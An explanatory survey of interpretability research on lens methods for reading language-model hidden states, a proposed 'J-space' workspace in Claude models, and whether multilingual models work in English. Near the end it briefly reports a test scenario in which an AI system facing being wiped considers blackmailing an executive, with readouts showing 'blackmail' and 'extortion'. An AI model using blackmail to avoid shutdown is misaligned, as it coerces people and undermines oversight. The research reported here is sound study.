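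In one experiment, the information was the language of a short passage, which the passage itself never named. The researchers swapped the lens vector for that language with the vector for another one, at the tokens of the question. With a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the model responded as follows:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
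| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The last row is a little surprising. If the model had compared the inserted sentence's language with the one named in its J-space, it should have answered "no", because both would have been French after the swap.

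Across eight passages, the answers to questions like the first four changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while the swap had little effect on the other two tasks. The name of the language appeared in the readouts about equally often in all the tasks, so nobody could have told from the readouts alone which responses depended on it.

*J-Space* interprets this as meaning that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, one for processing text automatically and one for reports and flexible reasoning. But the researchers changed only the hidden states at the question, so attention could still retrieve "Spanish" from the passage. The experiment therefore shows that the continuation doesn't depend on the language named at the question, but the continuation could still use the J-space.

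### Words that appear only when a task needs them

A second experiment avoids this problem by making the swap at every position. When a text has lines of a fixed width, the model has to track the length of each line to know where to break it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages and asked it to continue the text, state the length of a line, or give the first letter of that number spelled out.

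With one of these passages, the model broke its lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the readouts. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered "46". When they asked for the first letter of that number's name, numbers appeared at more positions and it answered "F". The researchers then swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties. The stated length became "65", one less than the expected 66, and the letter became "S", but the line breaks did not move.

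The unchanged line breaks are weak evidence, since exchanging two vectors that are both almost absent should change very little. The missing numbers matter more, because the model must represent the length somehow to break the lines correctly. It apparently does so in a form that the lens doesn't show, and produces the number words only when a question requires them.

The same thing happens with grammar and style. In another test, the researchers put a question before a passage, asking for either the next word or that word's part of speech. When the model was asked for the next word, it answered "unacceptable", an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the readouts. When it was asked for the part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The researchers found similar results for tense, tone, formality, grammatical number, and British or American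 spelling. For example, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour" although words for the dialect rarely or never appeared in the readouts. Gurnee and colleagues haven't found the mechanism that determines what enters the J-space.

### Holding a concept while copying a sentence

An instruction can also bring a concept into the J-space when the task doesn't require it. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the readouts contained words for the mental task, such as "fruit" and "imagine", and then "orange", which ranked first in several layers. In the last layers, the readouts shifted to the next token, "edly".

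The model could also hold the result of a calculation or count the characters in a line. After a line of 40 characters, the readouts contained "forty" and nearby numbers such as 39 and 41.

To find out how far the model can control this, the researchers compared four kinds of prompt, each in five to eight wordings. They counted a concept as present if it ranked first at any layer and position. For categories such as citrus fruits and for mental arithmetic, the results were:

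- Telling the model to concentrate on the concept brought it into the readouts on most trials.
- Mentioning the concept without any instruction worked almost as well.
- Telling the model not to think about the concept left it there about as often as a bare mention did.
- Saying that the concept was irrelevant to the task made it appear much less often than a bare mention did, in every model tested.

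The concept almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention it. Gurnee and colleagues compare the failure of "do not think about X" to the white bear effect, in which people think of a white bear more often after being told not to. But mentioning the concept is enough to explain the result in the model, so the prohibition may have no effect. The best evidence of control is that the concept appears less when the prompt calls it irrelevant, because that prompt also names it.

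Control was less consistent when the model had to count characters. For Opus 4.5, 14% to 56% of the top-ranked numbers matched the true line length, depending on how the researchers worded the instruction to count.

Representing a concept can be useful even when the model has been asked not to name it. In another experiment, prompts hinted at a concept without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The researchers asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. They kept 63 prompts on which the model did both reliably, then ablated the lens vector for the implied concept, which was "France" in this example.

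Ablating the "France" vector between 38% and 54% of the way through the layers barely affected the model's ability to name France. But it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake when it was supposed to name another country. Suppressing a different country's vector by the same amount had a much smaller effect. Ablating the "France" vector between 75% and 92% of the way through made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction. The earlier vector seems to help the model avoid the word, and the later one seems to help it say the word. This also complicates the idea that reports depend on the J-space, since naming France is a report and the earlier ablation barely affected it.

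### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

An instruction that changes a readout might also have changed the model's whole representation of the text. To check, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They measured how strongly the lens vector for "python" was present, and also built a probe from the average difference between hidden states on real Python and on other code. They removed the probe's J-space component so that it measured only what lay outside the J-space.

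They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts in each category. The instruction typically raised the name of the imagined property by several standard deviations, but moved the probe by no more than about one. Texts that really had the property moved the probe by three to six, sometimes without bringing the property's name into the readout. For example, real past-tense sentences moved the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the ranking.

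This suggests that the model labels the code as Python without processing it as Python. However, each probe measures only one direction, so the instruction could have changed parts of the hidden state that the probes don't measure. A probe built from real Python also probably responds to details of the code that imagining can't supply.

### Removing the ten strongest lens vectors

These experiments concern one concept at a time. For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position, over a narrow, medium or wide range of layers. They kept the vectors for the intact model's ten most likely output tokens, to disrupt its reasoning but not its choice of the next word. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

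On ordinary documents, the ablation changed the next-token prediction much less at most positions. Where it made a large difference, the prediction usually depended on something the model had to gather from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In those cases, the model still continued fluently, but more generically.

The researchers also measured the effect on fourteen tasks. Twelve of them fell into two groups:

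| Little or no loss, even with the widest range | Fell well below the smaller, intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a given text (SQuAD) | Summarising a text |
| Judging sentiment | Two-step questions |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA) | Translation |
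| | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
| | Writing sonnets |

The other two tasks used the same school maths problems. The ablation hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the table as a division between shallow processing and tasks that need flexible reasoning about the context. But the model also chooses or finds an answer in the left column's tasks, whereas it has to produce one in the right column's. MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, for example, but MMLU supplies the possible answers. The model could also still find the odd one out, even though this requires working out what the other items have in common. Sparing the most likely outputs may also not have protected words that the model was preparing to say later, and losing those would hurt free writing more than a choice between options. This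 objection applies less to two-step questions, because the swaps in those experiments changed the answer to one particular alternative.

*J-Space* suggests defining a task as automatic for a language model if it doesn't depend on the J-space, but this makes the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition. The paper's more informative proposal is that the model uses the J-space when it must pass an intermediate result to whatever later computation the context calls for. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need it. They also note that stronger ablations, or ablations in later layers, can damage coherence, so the separation between automatic and flexible tasks isn't absolute.

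People can learn to associate two overlapping signals without being aware of the connection, but they need to be aware of it when the signals are separated by a second or two. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, describes a possible further test based on this finding, an equivalent for Claude that Anthropic's Jack Lindsey devised in response. The model sees sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when many other words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent. Both versions require the same kind of answer, so the difference between choosing and producing can't explain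 this result.

### Reports of experience

The same kind of ablation changes how Claude models write about experience. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to narrate their stream of consciousness, and removed the ten strongest lens vectors between 38% and 54% of the way through the layers. The models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but their writing was more mechanical and detached. Another language model graded the texts for experiential language, and the scores fell sharply. Other changes of the same size to the hidden states had little effect. Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its descriptions changed in this way, so the researchers left it out.

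Before the ablation, "thinking" was among the top ten tokens in 58% of the readouts during these narrations, and "feeling" in 17%. Removing the vectors for words like these could make a text less experiential simply by making the words harder for the model to produce. The comparison with other changes of the same size rules out general damage, but not this explanation.

The effect also appeared when the model described other people. Descriptions of a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years became more like a log of events. In short stories, the ablation reduced experiential language but lowered the graded quality only slightly. The researchers conclude that the J-space supports rich descriptions of experience, whether the subject is the model or someone else. The result therefore doesn't show that the model's reports about itself describe anything it experiences.

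### How the J-space compares with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues designed many of these experiments around global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 and Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed into a theory of the brain. According to the theory, many specialised brain systems work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. A small selection of their contents enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the systems. We can then report it, reason with it and use it to decide what to do.

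To look for something like broadcasting, the researchers first measured how strongly the model's MLPs respond to lens vectors. For a direction $v$ in layer $\ell$, they fed $v$ alone into the next layer's MLP and compared the size of the output with the typical size for random directions $u$:

$$\mathrm{gain}(v)=\frac{\|\mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v)\|}{\mathrm{median}_u\,\|\mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(u)\|}$$

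Before the workspace layers, lens vectors had a gain of about 1, no more than random directions. Their gain rose to roughly 10 in the workspace layers and fell again near the end. For the directions that individual MLP neurons write to, the gain stayed near 1 throughout. Lens vectors also seem to reach many neurons. The researchers matched each neuron with the direction closest to its weights, choosing from equal numbers of lens vectors and directions from neurons in adjacent layers. The share of neurons whose closest match was a lens vector rose from about 15% before the workspace layers to 60–65% within them.

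Attention can carry the same content to later positions. The model needs the 1% of attention heads that pass on lens vectors most faithfully in order to report planted concepts, and these heads also help maintain the readouts on ordinary text. When the researchers switched them off, 67% of the readout's top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25 at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. The model's predicted next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. So these heads affect the contents of the J-space much more than the immediate output.

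Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, point out a weakness in this evidence. The lens favours directions with large effects on the output, so those directions would be expected to have large effects inside the model too, possibly through many unrelated mechanisms. Butlin and colleagues consider the attention-head results the right kind of evidence for a shared mechanism, but find them inconclusive. The scores are averages, so each head might carry only part of the J-space.

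### Committing to one interpretation

The theory also predicts that information enters the workspace abruptly. When a person becomes aware of a faint image, brain activity surges and spreads about a quarter of a second after the image appears. Neuroscientists call this surge ignition. An image just below the threshold of awareness causes only a brief local response, and one at the threshold can cause either response.

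Gurnee and colleagues tested for something similar by giving the model an ambiguous word. They mixed the initial vectors for two countries, A and B, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___":

$$e_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,e_B+\alpha\,e_A$$

They then measured how far the hidden state $h(\alpha)$ at that position had moved from the state for pure B towards the state for pure A:

$$s(\alpha)=\frac{(h(\alpha)-h(0))\cdot(h(1)-h(0))}{\|h(1)-h(0)\|^2}$$

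The share $s$ measures how far the hidden state is from B towards A, with 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. With 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, $s$ followed the input mixture fairly closely in the early layers, so an input that was 40% A gave a hidden state about 40% of the way to A. From about 38% of the way through the model, the hidden state stayed close to one country until the mixture reached a threshold, then switched to the other.

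An average near the middle could hide sentences that fell clearly on one side or the other, so the researchers also looked at individual trials with the most ambiguous mixtures. In the early layers, most hidden states lay about halfway between the two countries. By about the middle layers, the J-space component had usually moved close to one of them, while the rest of the hidden state often did so only in later layers.

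This supports the boundary at the start of the workspace layers, but it is weaker evidence for ignition. The whole hidden state settles on one interpretation, with the J-space only somewhat ahead. Successive nonlinear layers could also sharpen an ambiguous input without any competition for a shared workspace.

Dehaene and Naccache wrote in their first draft that ignition still needed to be demonstrated. They later added that this experiment shows the J-space moving quickly to an all-or-none representation. They also propose showing images of varying contrast to a model, to see whether the J-space switches on at a threshold while earlier layers respond gradually.

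### What a single pass lacks

In the brain, loops between regions sustain the contents of the workspace. A standard transformer has no such loops within a single pass, because each hidden state goes through the layers only once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that successive layers can replace a loop for a limited number of steps, since a loop that runs ten times is equivalent to ten identical consecutive layers. For longer reasoning, the model has to generate tokens and process them as input, and each token can carry much less information than a hidden state.

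The brain has to keep a thought active or risk losing it, while a transformer can use attention to retrieve hidden states from any earlier position. The transformer's workspace therefore has less need to preserve anything, and its contents can change more abruptly from one token to the next.

Dehaene and Naccache agree that layers and generated text partly make up for the missing loops. But they say a model without activity of its own can't reproduce the patterns of spontaneous brain activity that distinguish waking from sleep or anaesthesia. They also note that, in their theory, the brain's workspace depends on particular neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same hidden states that hold everything else.

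The theory's specialised systems are also missing from the evidence. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't shown that processing outside the J-space takes place in separate modules. Without such modules, Butlin and colleagues argue, it is less clear what broadcasting to the whole system would mean. They distinguish three claims of increasing strength:

1. Some representations are available for reports and flexible reasoning.
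2. These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms governing what enters it and what it affects.
3. The stream has the structure that global workspace theory describes.

They find strong support for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. They consider the case for a "global workspace" inconclusive, though they don't object to the name. The experiments with Spanish and with line lengths fit this assessment, because they show that the same information can be available for one use and not for another, but not that everything available passes through one shared system.

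### Access and experience

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, reporting and controlling action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what having an experience is like. Gurnee and colleagues make claims only about the functions associated with access and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

Their commentators disagree about how much the distinction matters. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace, and they expect the apparent further problem of experience to disappear as scientists explain the processing in more detail. They think Claude has many of the ingredients of consciousness but advise caution because it lacks a body and doesn't form lasting memories of its conversations.

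Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has produced so far. The results make them modestly more inclined to think such models have experiences, but they remain highly uncertain. Scientists developed global workspace theory mainly to explain why people are conscious of some things and not others. The theory could therefore leave out conditions for consciousness that every person meets but a language model doesn't, such as having living cells or a body to regulate.

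## Does an English readout mean the model thinks in English?

When a language model answers in Chinese, the readouts from its middle layers often contain English words. A lens has to express every concept as a token, and most tokens belong to some language, even if the model's own representation of the concept doesn't. So the readouts alone don't show that the model translates the question into English, works out the answer and translates it back.

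### From "fleur" to "花"

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then the French word "fleur", which the model had to translate as "花" ("flower"). The researchers chose single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations, so they could compare the probabilities of "花" and "flower" at every layer. They used the logit lens because the tuned lens might have shown "花" even at layers where the hidden states were closer to English.

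In the largest model, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

- **Layers 1–40:** The readout spread its probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, and neither word stood out.
- **Layers 41–70:** A few tokens took most of the probability, and the English word was ahead of the Chinese one.
- **Layers 71–80:** The Chinese word took over.

The pattern was similar in the two smaller models and on prompts that asked for a missing word in a Chinese sentence. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese token rose alongside the English one. English still came first when the model repeated French, German or Russian words. Wendler and colleagues suspect the vocabulary is partly responsible, since every Chinese word in the test was a single token but only 13% of the Russian words were.

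They didn't conclude that Llama-2 translates into English internally. They also measured how closely a hidden state $h$ lines up with the token vectors $u_t$, which are the rows of the unembedding matrix:

$$E(h)^2=\frac{\mathrm{mean}_{t}\,\cos^2(h,u_t)}{\mathrm{mean}_{s,t}\,\cos^2(u_s,u_t)}$$

A typical token vector has an $E$ of about 1. In the largest model, the $E$ of the hidden states stayed at about 0.2 until layer 70, then rose to about 0.3. So while English words topped the readouts, most of each hidden state lay in directions that hardly affect any token's score. The model could use those directions for other information, such as the context or the language of the answer.

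Wendler and colleagues therefore suggest that the middle layers work with concepts rather than words of any particular language. Because the model learned mostly from English text, these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. On this view, English is a pivot only in that it biases the concepts.

### An English swap changes a Chinese answer

These readouts can't show whether the model uses the representation the lens decodes as "flower" to arrive at "花". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test of whether Claude uses such representations. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), Claude answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers used a coordinate swap to replace "big" and "bigger" with "long"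 and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long").

The readouts also contained the English word "Chinese". Gurnee and colleagues take this to suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English" and separately represents the language it should translate into. Their swap of "Spanish" for "French" fits the idea that the model represents the target language separately.

The antonym test rules out the possibility that the English words were an unused by-product of the computation. It is weaker evidence about how the model reached its answer than the swap of "spider" for "ant" was, because "long" and "长" mean the same thing. Their vectors probably overlap, so adding the vector for "long" may have promoted the Chinese answer directly. Even then, something else in the model must have made it answer in Chinese rather than English.

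### How a shared concept can look English

Neel Nanda suggests a different explanation in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. He expects the vectors for the same word in two languages to be similar, differing mainly by a component that represents the language. But English token vectors might be slightly longer, perhaps because English words are more common. Longer vectors produce more extreme scores, both high and low, and a readout shows only the highest, so English words would appear in it more often.

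Suppose that hidden states have two numbers. The first is the amount of the concept "flower", and the second is positive for English and negative for Chinese. The token vectors are (1.2, 0.6) for "flower" and (1, −0.5) for "花". They are mirror images, except that the English one is 20% longer. A middle layer holds the state (5, 0), which contains the concept but nothing about language:

$$(5,0)\cdot(1.2,\,0.6)=6,\qquad (5,0)\cdot(1,\,-0.5)=5$$

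If these are the only two tokens, the softmax gives "flower" a probability of 0.73. Suppose the later layers then subtract 3 from the second number because the answer has to be in Chinese. The scores become 4.2 and 6.5, which gives "花" a probability of 0.91. The readout has switched from English to Chinese, much as it did in Llama-2, although the model never represented anything as English.

Differences in length of this size are plausible. In the largest Llama-2, the token vectors' lengths average 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23, though these figures don't show whether the English vectors are longer. The Llama-2 readouts are good evidence that the model represents the right concept well before it predicts the Chinese word, but they can't show whether the English bias is in the concepts or in the token vectors.

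The antonym test can't fully distinguish them either. Suppose each English lens vector is a concept $g$ plus the same English component $e$. If the hidden state contains $a$ units of "big" and $b$ units of "long", the swap changes it by

$$(a-b)\big[(g_{\text{long}}+e)-(g_{\text{big}}+e)\big]=(a-b)\,(g_{\text{long}}-g_{\text{big}})$$

The English component cancels, so the swap replaces one concept with another. It would work just as well if the model used the concepts in a form not specific to any language.

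A more informative test would compare this swap with one that uses the lens vectors for the Chinese words at the same layers. Nanda's group used Chinese tokens for the intermediate concepts as a baseline on Qwen 3.6 27B, and considers the multilingual result replicated for both readouts and interventions. Nanda concludes that Claude seems to represent things in English by default, but he suspects that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English.

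Steering experiments provide some evidence for an English bias that doesn't depend on token vectors. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, steered four open models towards topics such as animals while the models wrote in Dutch, French, German or Mandarin. They built the steering vectors from hidden states on example sentences, and counted a trial as successful if the output contained the target word and was still coherent. Vectors built from English sentences generally worked better than vectors built from sentences in the output language. If the concepts were language-neutral, the source language should have made little difference. But the models may process English more consistently, which would make the English vectors less noisy estimates of a shared concept.

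Schut and colleagues also mixed hidden states from the same question in two languages, such as "The capital of Canada is" and its Dutch translation. The models generally gave the right capital about as often as they did in the two original languages. We'd expect this if a hidden state is roughly the sum of a fact and a language, because mixing then changes only the language. However, the models tended to answer the mixed questions in English, so the two languages didn't have equal influence.

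### Models trained on less English

If the bias comes from the training text, a different mix of languages should change it. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens to compare Llama-2 with two models built for Japanese. Swallow is a version of Llama-2 trained further on text that was 90% Japanese. LLM-jp learned from equal amounts of English and Japanese from the start.

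When the models had to produce Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers showed English and Swallow's showed both languages. LLM-jp's showed mostly Japanese, with almost no English when it repeated a Japanese word or filled in a missing one. LLM-jp's readouts leaned towards English when the answer was in French and towards Japanese when it was in Chinese, which shares many characters with Japanese. A model can therefore have two prominent languages in its middle layers, and which one is more prominent can change with the task.

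Zhong and colleagues also asked questions whose answers differ between cultures, such as the month when the school year starts in Japan. In the middle layers, the lens at first favored the answer that fits the culture of the language it was showing, then moved towards the right answer in later layers. Longer English vectors can't easily explain this, because the wrong month is a different answer, not the English word for the right one. This result is better evidence that English affects the content of the computation, but the researchers asked only a few questions and read the answers with a lens without intervening on them.

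The amount of English also varied across the four models that Schut and colleagues studied. They had each model write sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the readouts. In Mandarin, the equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which its developers trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Aya and Llama, articles and prepositions rarely did. For example, while Llama was writing about a boat on a lake in French, the readouts contained "water", "lake" and "sun", but no English versions of "le" or "du". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model writes a whole English sentence internally and then translates it.

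More recent Japanese models show a similar effect of training. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applies the logit lens to the first token of a model's written reasoning. Qwen-3 shifts to English at an earlier layer than Swallow and another Japanese model, CAT-Thinking. The two Japanese models look alike through most of their layers, but in the last few, Swallow turns to English and CAT-Thinking to other languages. So the language that leads in most layers doesn't determine the language in which the model starts to write.

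A model doesn't need English to develop shared concepts. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on different mixtures of languages, including one with equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese and no English. They broke the computation down into features and measured how evenly each feature responded to the languages:

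$$H(f)=-\sum_l p_l(f)\log p_l(f)$$

Here $p_l(f)$ is the share of the feature's active sequences that are in language $l$. A feature that responds only to Arabic has an $H$ of zero, and one that responds equally to every language has the highest possible $H$. In the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers were the most evenly shared across languages, and features near the input and output were more specific to one language. The model without English showed the same pattern, with sharing highest at layers 5 and 6, so a shared middle stage can develop without English as a pivot, at least in models this small (about 178 million parameters). Harrasse and colleagues could also suppress one output language and substitute another by changing a small set of language features in the final layers.

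### The lens can change the language

The text that researchers use to fit a Jacobian lens also biases its readout. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted separate lenses on English, Chinese and German text and applied them to the same hidden states. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens showed "London" and the Chinese lens showed its Chinese name, "伦敦". The table shows how often the top token differed between lenses across 80 prompts, or 90 for German, with each lens fitted on 100 texts. Each range covers four layers.

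| Model | Text used for the two lenses | Prompts with different top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and Chinese | 51–80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and German | 29–80% |
| Ministral-3-8B | English and Chinese | 64–100% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Two samples in the same language | 1–10% |

The averaging over texts may explain this. In English text, strengthening the concept of London makes the model more likely to write "London", because the later layers turn the concept into a word in the language of the text. In Chinese text, the same change should make "伦敦" more likely. The average therefore includes the final step, in which the model turns a concept into a word, and the lens applies that step to every hidden state it reads.

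The English and Chinese lenses often showed similar content through different tokens. He and colleagues broke the token vectors down into features that several tokens share, and looked for the feature that contributed most to each lens's top token. When the two lenses showed different tokens, the main feature was the same in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. In the other cases, the choice of text may have changed the content as well as the language.

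The logit lens isn't fitted on any text, so fitting text can't explain the results on Llama-2. But the logit lens also seems to favour English more than other methods do. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared it with the tuned lens and with a method that doesn't produce words. That method learns which region of the hidden-state space each language usually occupies, then checks which region a new hidden state falls into. On the same non-English questions, the logit lens gave the most weight to English, while the other two methods favoured the language of the task. The gap was especially large for models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1.

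This doesn't prove the logit lens wrong. The tuned lens may hide an English stage, and the regions come from hidden states on text in each language, so they may mostly reflect the language of the input. Bayazit and colleagues point out that nobody can observe a model's internal language directly. An English word in a readout is therefore much better evidence of which concept is present than of which language the model works in.

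### Chinese words for English sentences

Readouts for English text can also contain Chinese tokens. Nanda and his students Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia noticed this while replicating Anthropic's work using Qwen 3.6 27B. One group of four tokens included "什么意思" ("what meaning"), "是什么意思" ("what does it mean") and "这句话" ("this sentence"). These first appeared at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line," where it isn't clear whether the text is a story or a poem. "Song" or "poem" appeared soon after. When the researchers added text that made the meaning clear, the Chinese tokens became much less common and the genre tokens appeared earlier.

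The same tokens also appeared on crossword clues, wordplay and gibberish, and much less often on Wikipedia articles. Qwen has single Chinese tokens for phrases that take several tokens in English, so only the Chinese versions can appear in a readout. This is a simpler explanation for the tokens than Qwen thinking about ambiguity in Chinese. Nanda suspects that English models have similar representations that this lens can't show.

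To test whether these representations affect Qwen's responses, the researchers subtracted the lens vectors for these tokens while the model responded to puns, rhyming verse and sentences marked "(wordplay)". Normally, Qwen recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun. With the vectors subtracted, it praised the egg's nutritional value instead. Another language model judged how often Qwen recognised the context across 50 responses to each of six prompts. Qwen recognised it less often with the vectors subtracted, and the drop was larger than when the researchers subtracted the vector for a random token.

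The researchers had chosen the six prompts because the Chinese tokens were prominent in them, and for each prompt they used the strongest steering that still left the text coherent. Steering at a single position didn't work, and ablating the vectors had little effect. Nanda thinks the tokens probably reflect a real process of working out what a sentence means. But he calls the results preliminary because the tokens could also be a sign of confusion or a side effect of that process, and because strong steering can damage a model in ways that are hard to rule out.

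## What can be read when no single token names the idea?

The Jacobian lens has one vector for each token, so it can show "spider" but not "blackmail", which takes more than one token. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a test in which an AI system learns that it is due to be wiped and that an executive is having an affair. At one position, the top entries were "black" and "ext", apparently the first pieces of "blackmail" and "extortion". Someone who knows the scenario can guess the rest, but "black" could also be the start of "black hole" or "black coffee". Adding the vectors for all the pieces doesn't solve the problem because, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out, "black hole" and "hole black" would then have the same vector.

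A list of words also leaves out how the words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a thought about one spider with eight legs or about eight spiders with legs. Rebuilding the hidden state as a sum of lens vectors has the same limitation, since a sum doesn't record which word belongs with which. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well assign roles to its concepts or combine them into relations, but the lens can't show this.

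Several methods return whole words, phrases or paragraphs, which can express more than a list of tokens. Most of these methods take more compute, and some can produce fluent descriptions of things that aren't in the hidden state.

### A direction for longer words

The template lens, also from Gurnee and colleagues, gives a direction to any word on a list chosen in advance. They used about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages on varied topics that led up to $w$ and stopped just before it, without using it earlier. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged its hidden states at the last position. From this average, $\mu_w(\ell)$, they calculated the word's template at layer $\ell$:

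$$t_w(\ell) = (\Sigma_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1}\big(\mu_w(\ell) - \mu(\ell)\big)$$

Here $\mu(\ell)$ is the average over the passages for all words, and subtracting it removes what those passages have in common. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ records how much the hidden states vary in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, which is called whitening, gives less weight to directions in which the hidden states vary a lot anyway. Adding $\lambda I$, a small multiple of the identity matrix, keeps the inverse stable.

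Suppose hidden states have two numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and the average state before "blackmail" differs from the overall average by (2, 1). If we use this difference as the direction for "blackmail" without whitening, an unrelated state that differs from the overall average by (10, 0) scores 20, while the average "blackmail" state scores 5. If we ignore $\lambda$, whitening changes the direction to (0.02, 1). The unrelated state then scores 0.2 and the average "blackmail" state scores 1.04.

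On the blackmail transcript, the template lens showed "blackmail" at the position where the Jacobian lens had shown "black". The researchers then tested both lenses on 126 questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, counting a concept as found if it reached the top ten. The Jacobian lens did well on single-token concepts but much worse on longer ones, even when the researchers averaged the scores of a concept's tokens. The template lens did about equally well at every length.

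Swaps followed the same pattern in 112 pairs of concepts, 59 of which involved concepts longer than one token. For example, the model gave "Russian" as the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. When the researchers swapped the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the answer became "German". Swapping the lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" didn't have this effect.

Hidden states don't follow a bell curve. If they did, a template would, by Stein's theorem, approximate the average slope of the probability of $w$, which is close to what the Jacobian lens measures. The template lens has some of the tuned lens's faults. In early layers, it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate concept. It is also less reliable in the last layer, where the word the model wrote next was in the top ten only 67% of the time, even when counting only words on the list. A few words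 appeared in the readouts of many unrelated texts, so the researchers removed them from the list.

### Proposing phrases and checking them

No list can contain every phrase a model might represent, so the Concept Lens, introduced in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, generates candidates for each hidden state and then scores them. It takes tokens from a Jacobian lens readout as possible first tokens of a phrase, and the model completes each phrase after rereading the prompt. Given the correct first token and the prompt, the models completed the concept correctly in 89.9% of cases.

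To score a candidate such as "black hole", the method prompts the model to remember the concept, then adds the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." It takes the hidden states from this unrelated sentence and subtracts what they normally contain. The remainder should mostly represent the concept, and the method compares its direction with that of the original hidden state. The team checked this step by splitting words that are normally single tokens, such as "airport", in two. In 98.0 to 99.8% of cases, the resulting direction was closer to the lens vector for the whole word than to those for the other 499 words tested. Averaging the vectors for the two pieces identified the right word in at most 66.8% of cases.

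Across 2,400 prompts on each of five open models, the full method put the intermediate concept in the top ten 36.6% of the time. Using the R-lens, another token lens, to suggest the first pieces raised this to 54.5%, while a template lens reached 21.7%. Most failures came from the first step. Adding the correct concept to the candidates put it in the top ten in at least 80% of cases on every model. But the model proposes candidates after rereading the prompt, so a phrase may be one it can infer from the text rather than one it had already worked out, and only the score can distinguish these cases.

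Gurnee and colleagues' oracle lens instead proposes phrases from the hidden state alone. They built it for Claude Haiku 4.5 by training two more models. They trained the first to turn any phrase into a vector like those of the template lens, then froze it. They used reinforcement learning to train the second, the oracle, to propose phrases whose vectors have a weighted sum, with no negative weights, close to the hidden state. On new text from the assistant's turns, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the whitened variance, which is the variance after rescaling the hidden states so that all directions vary about equally.

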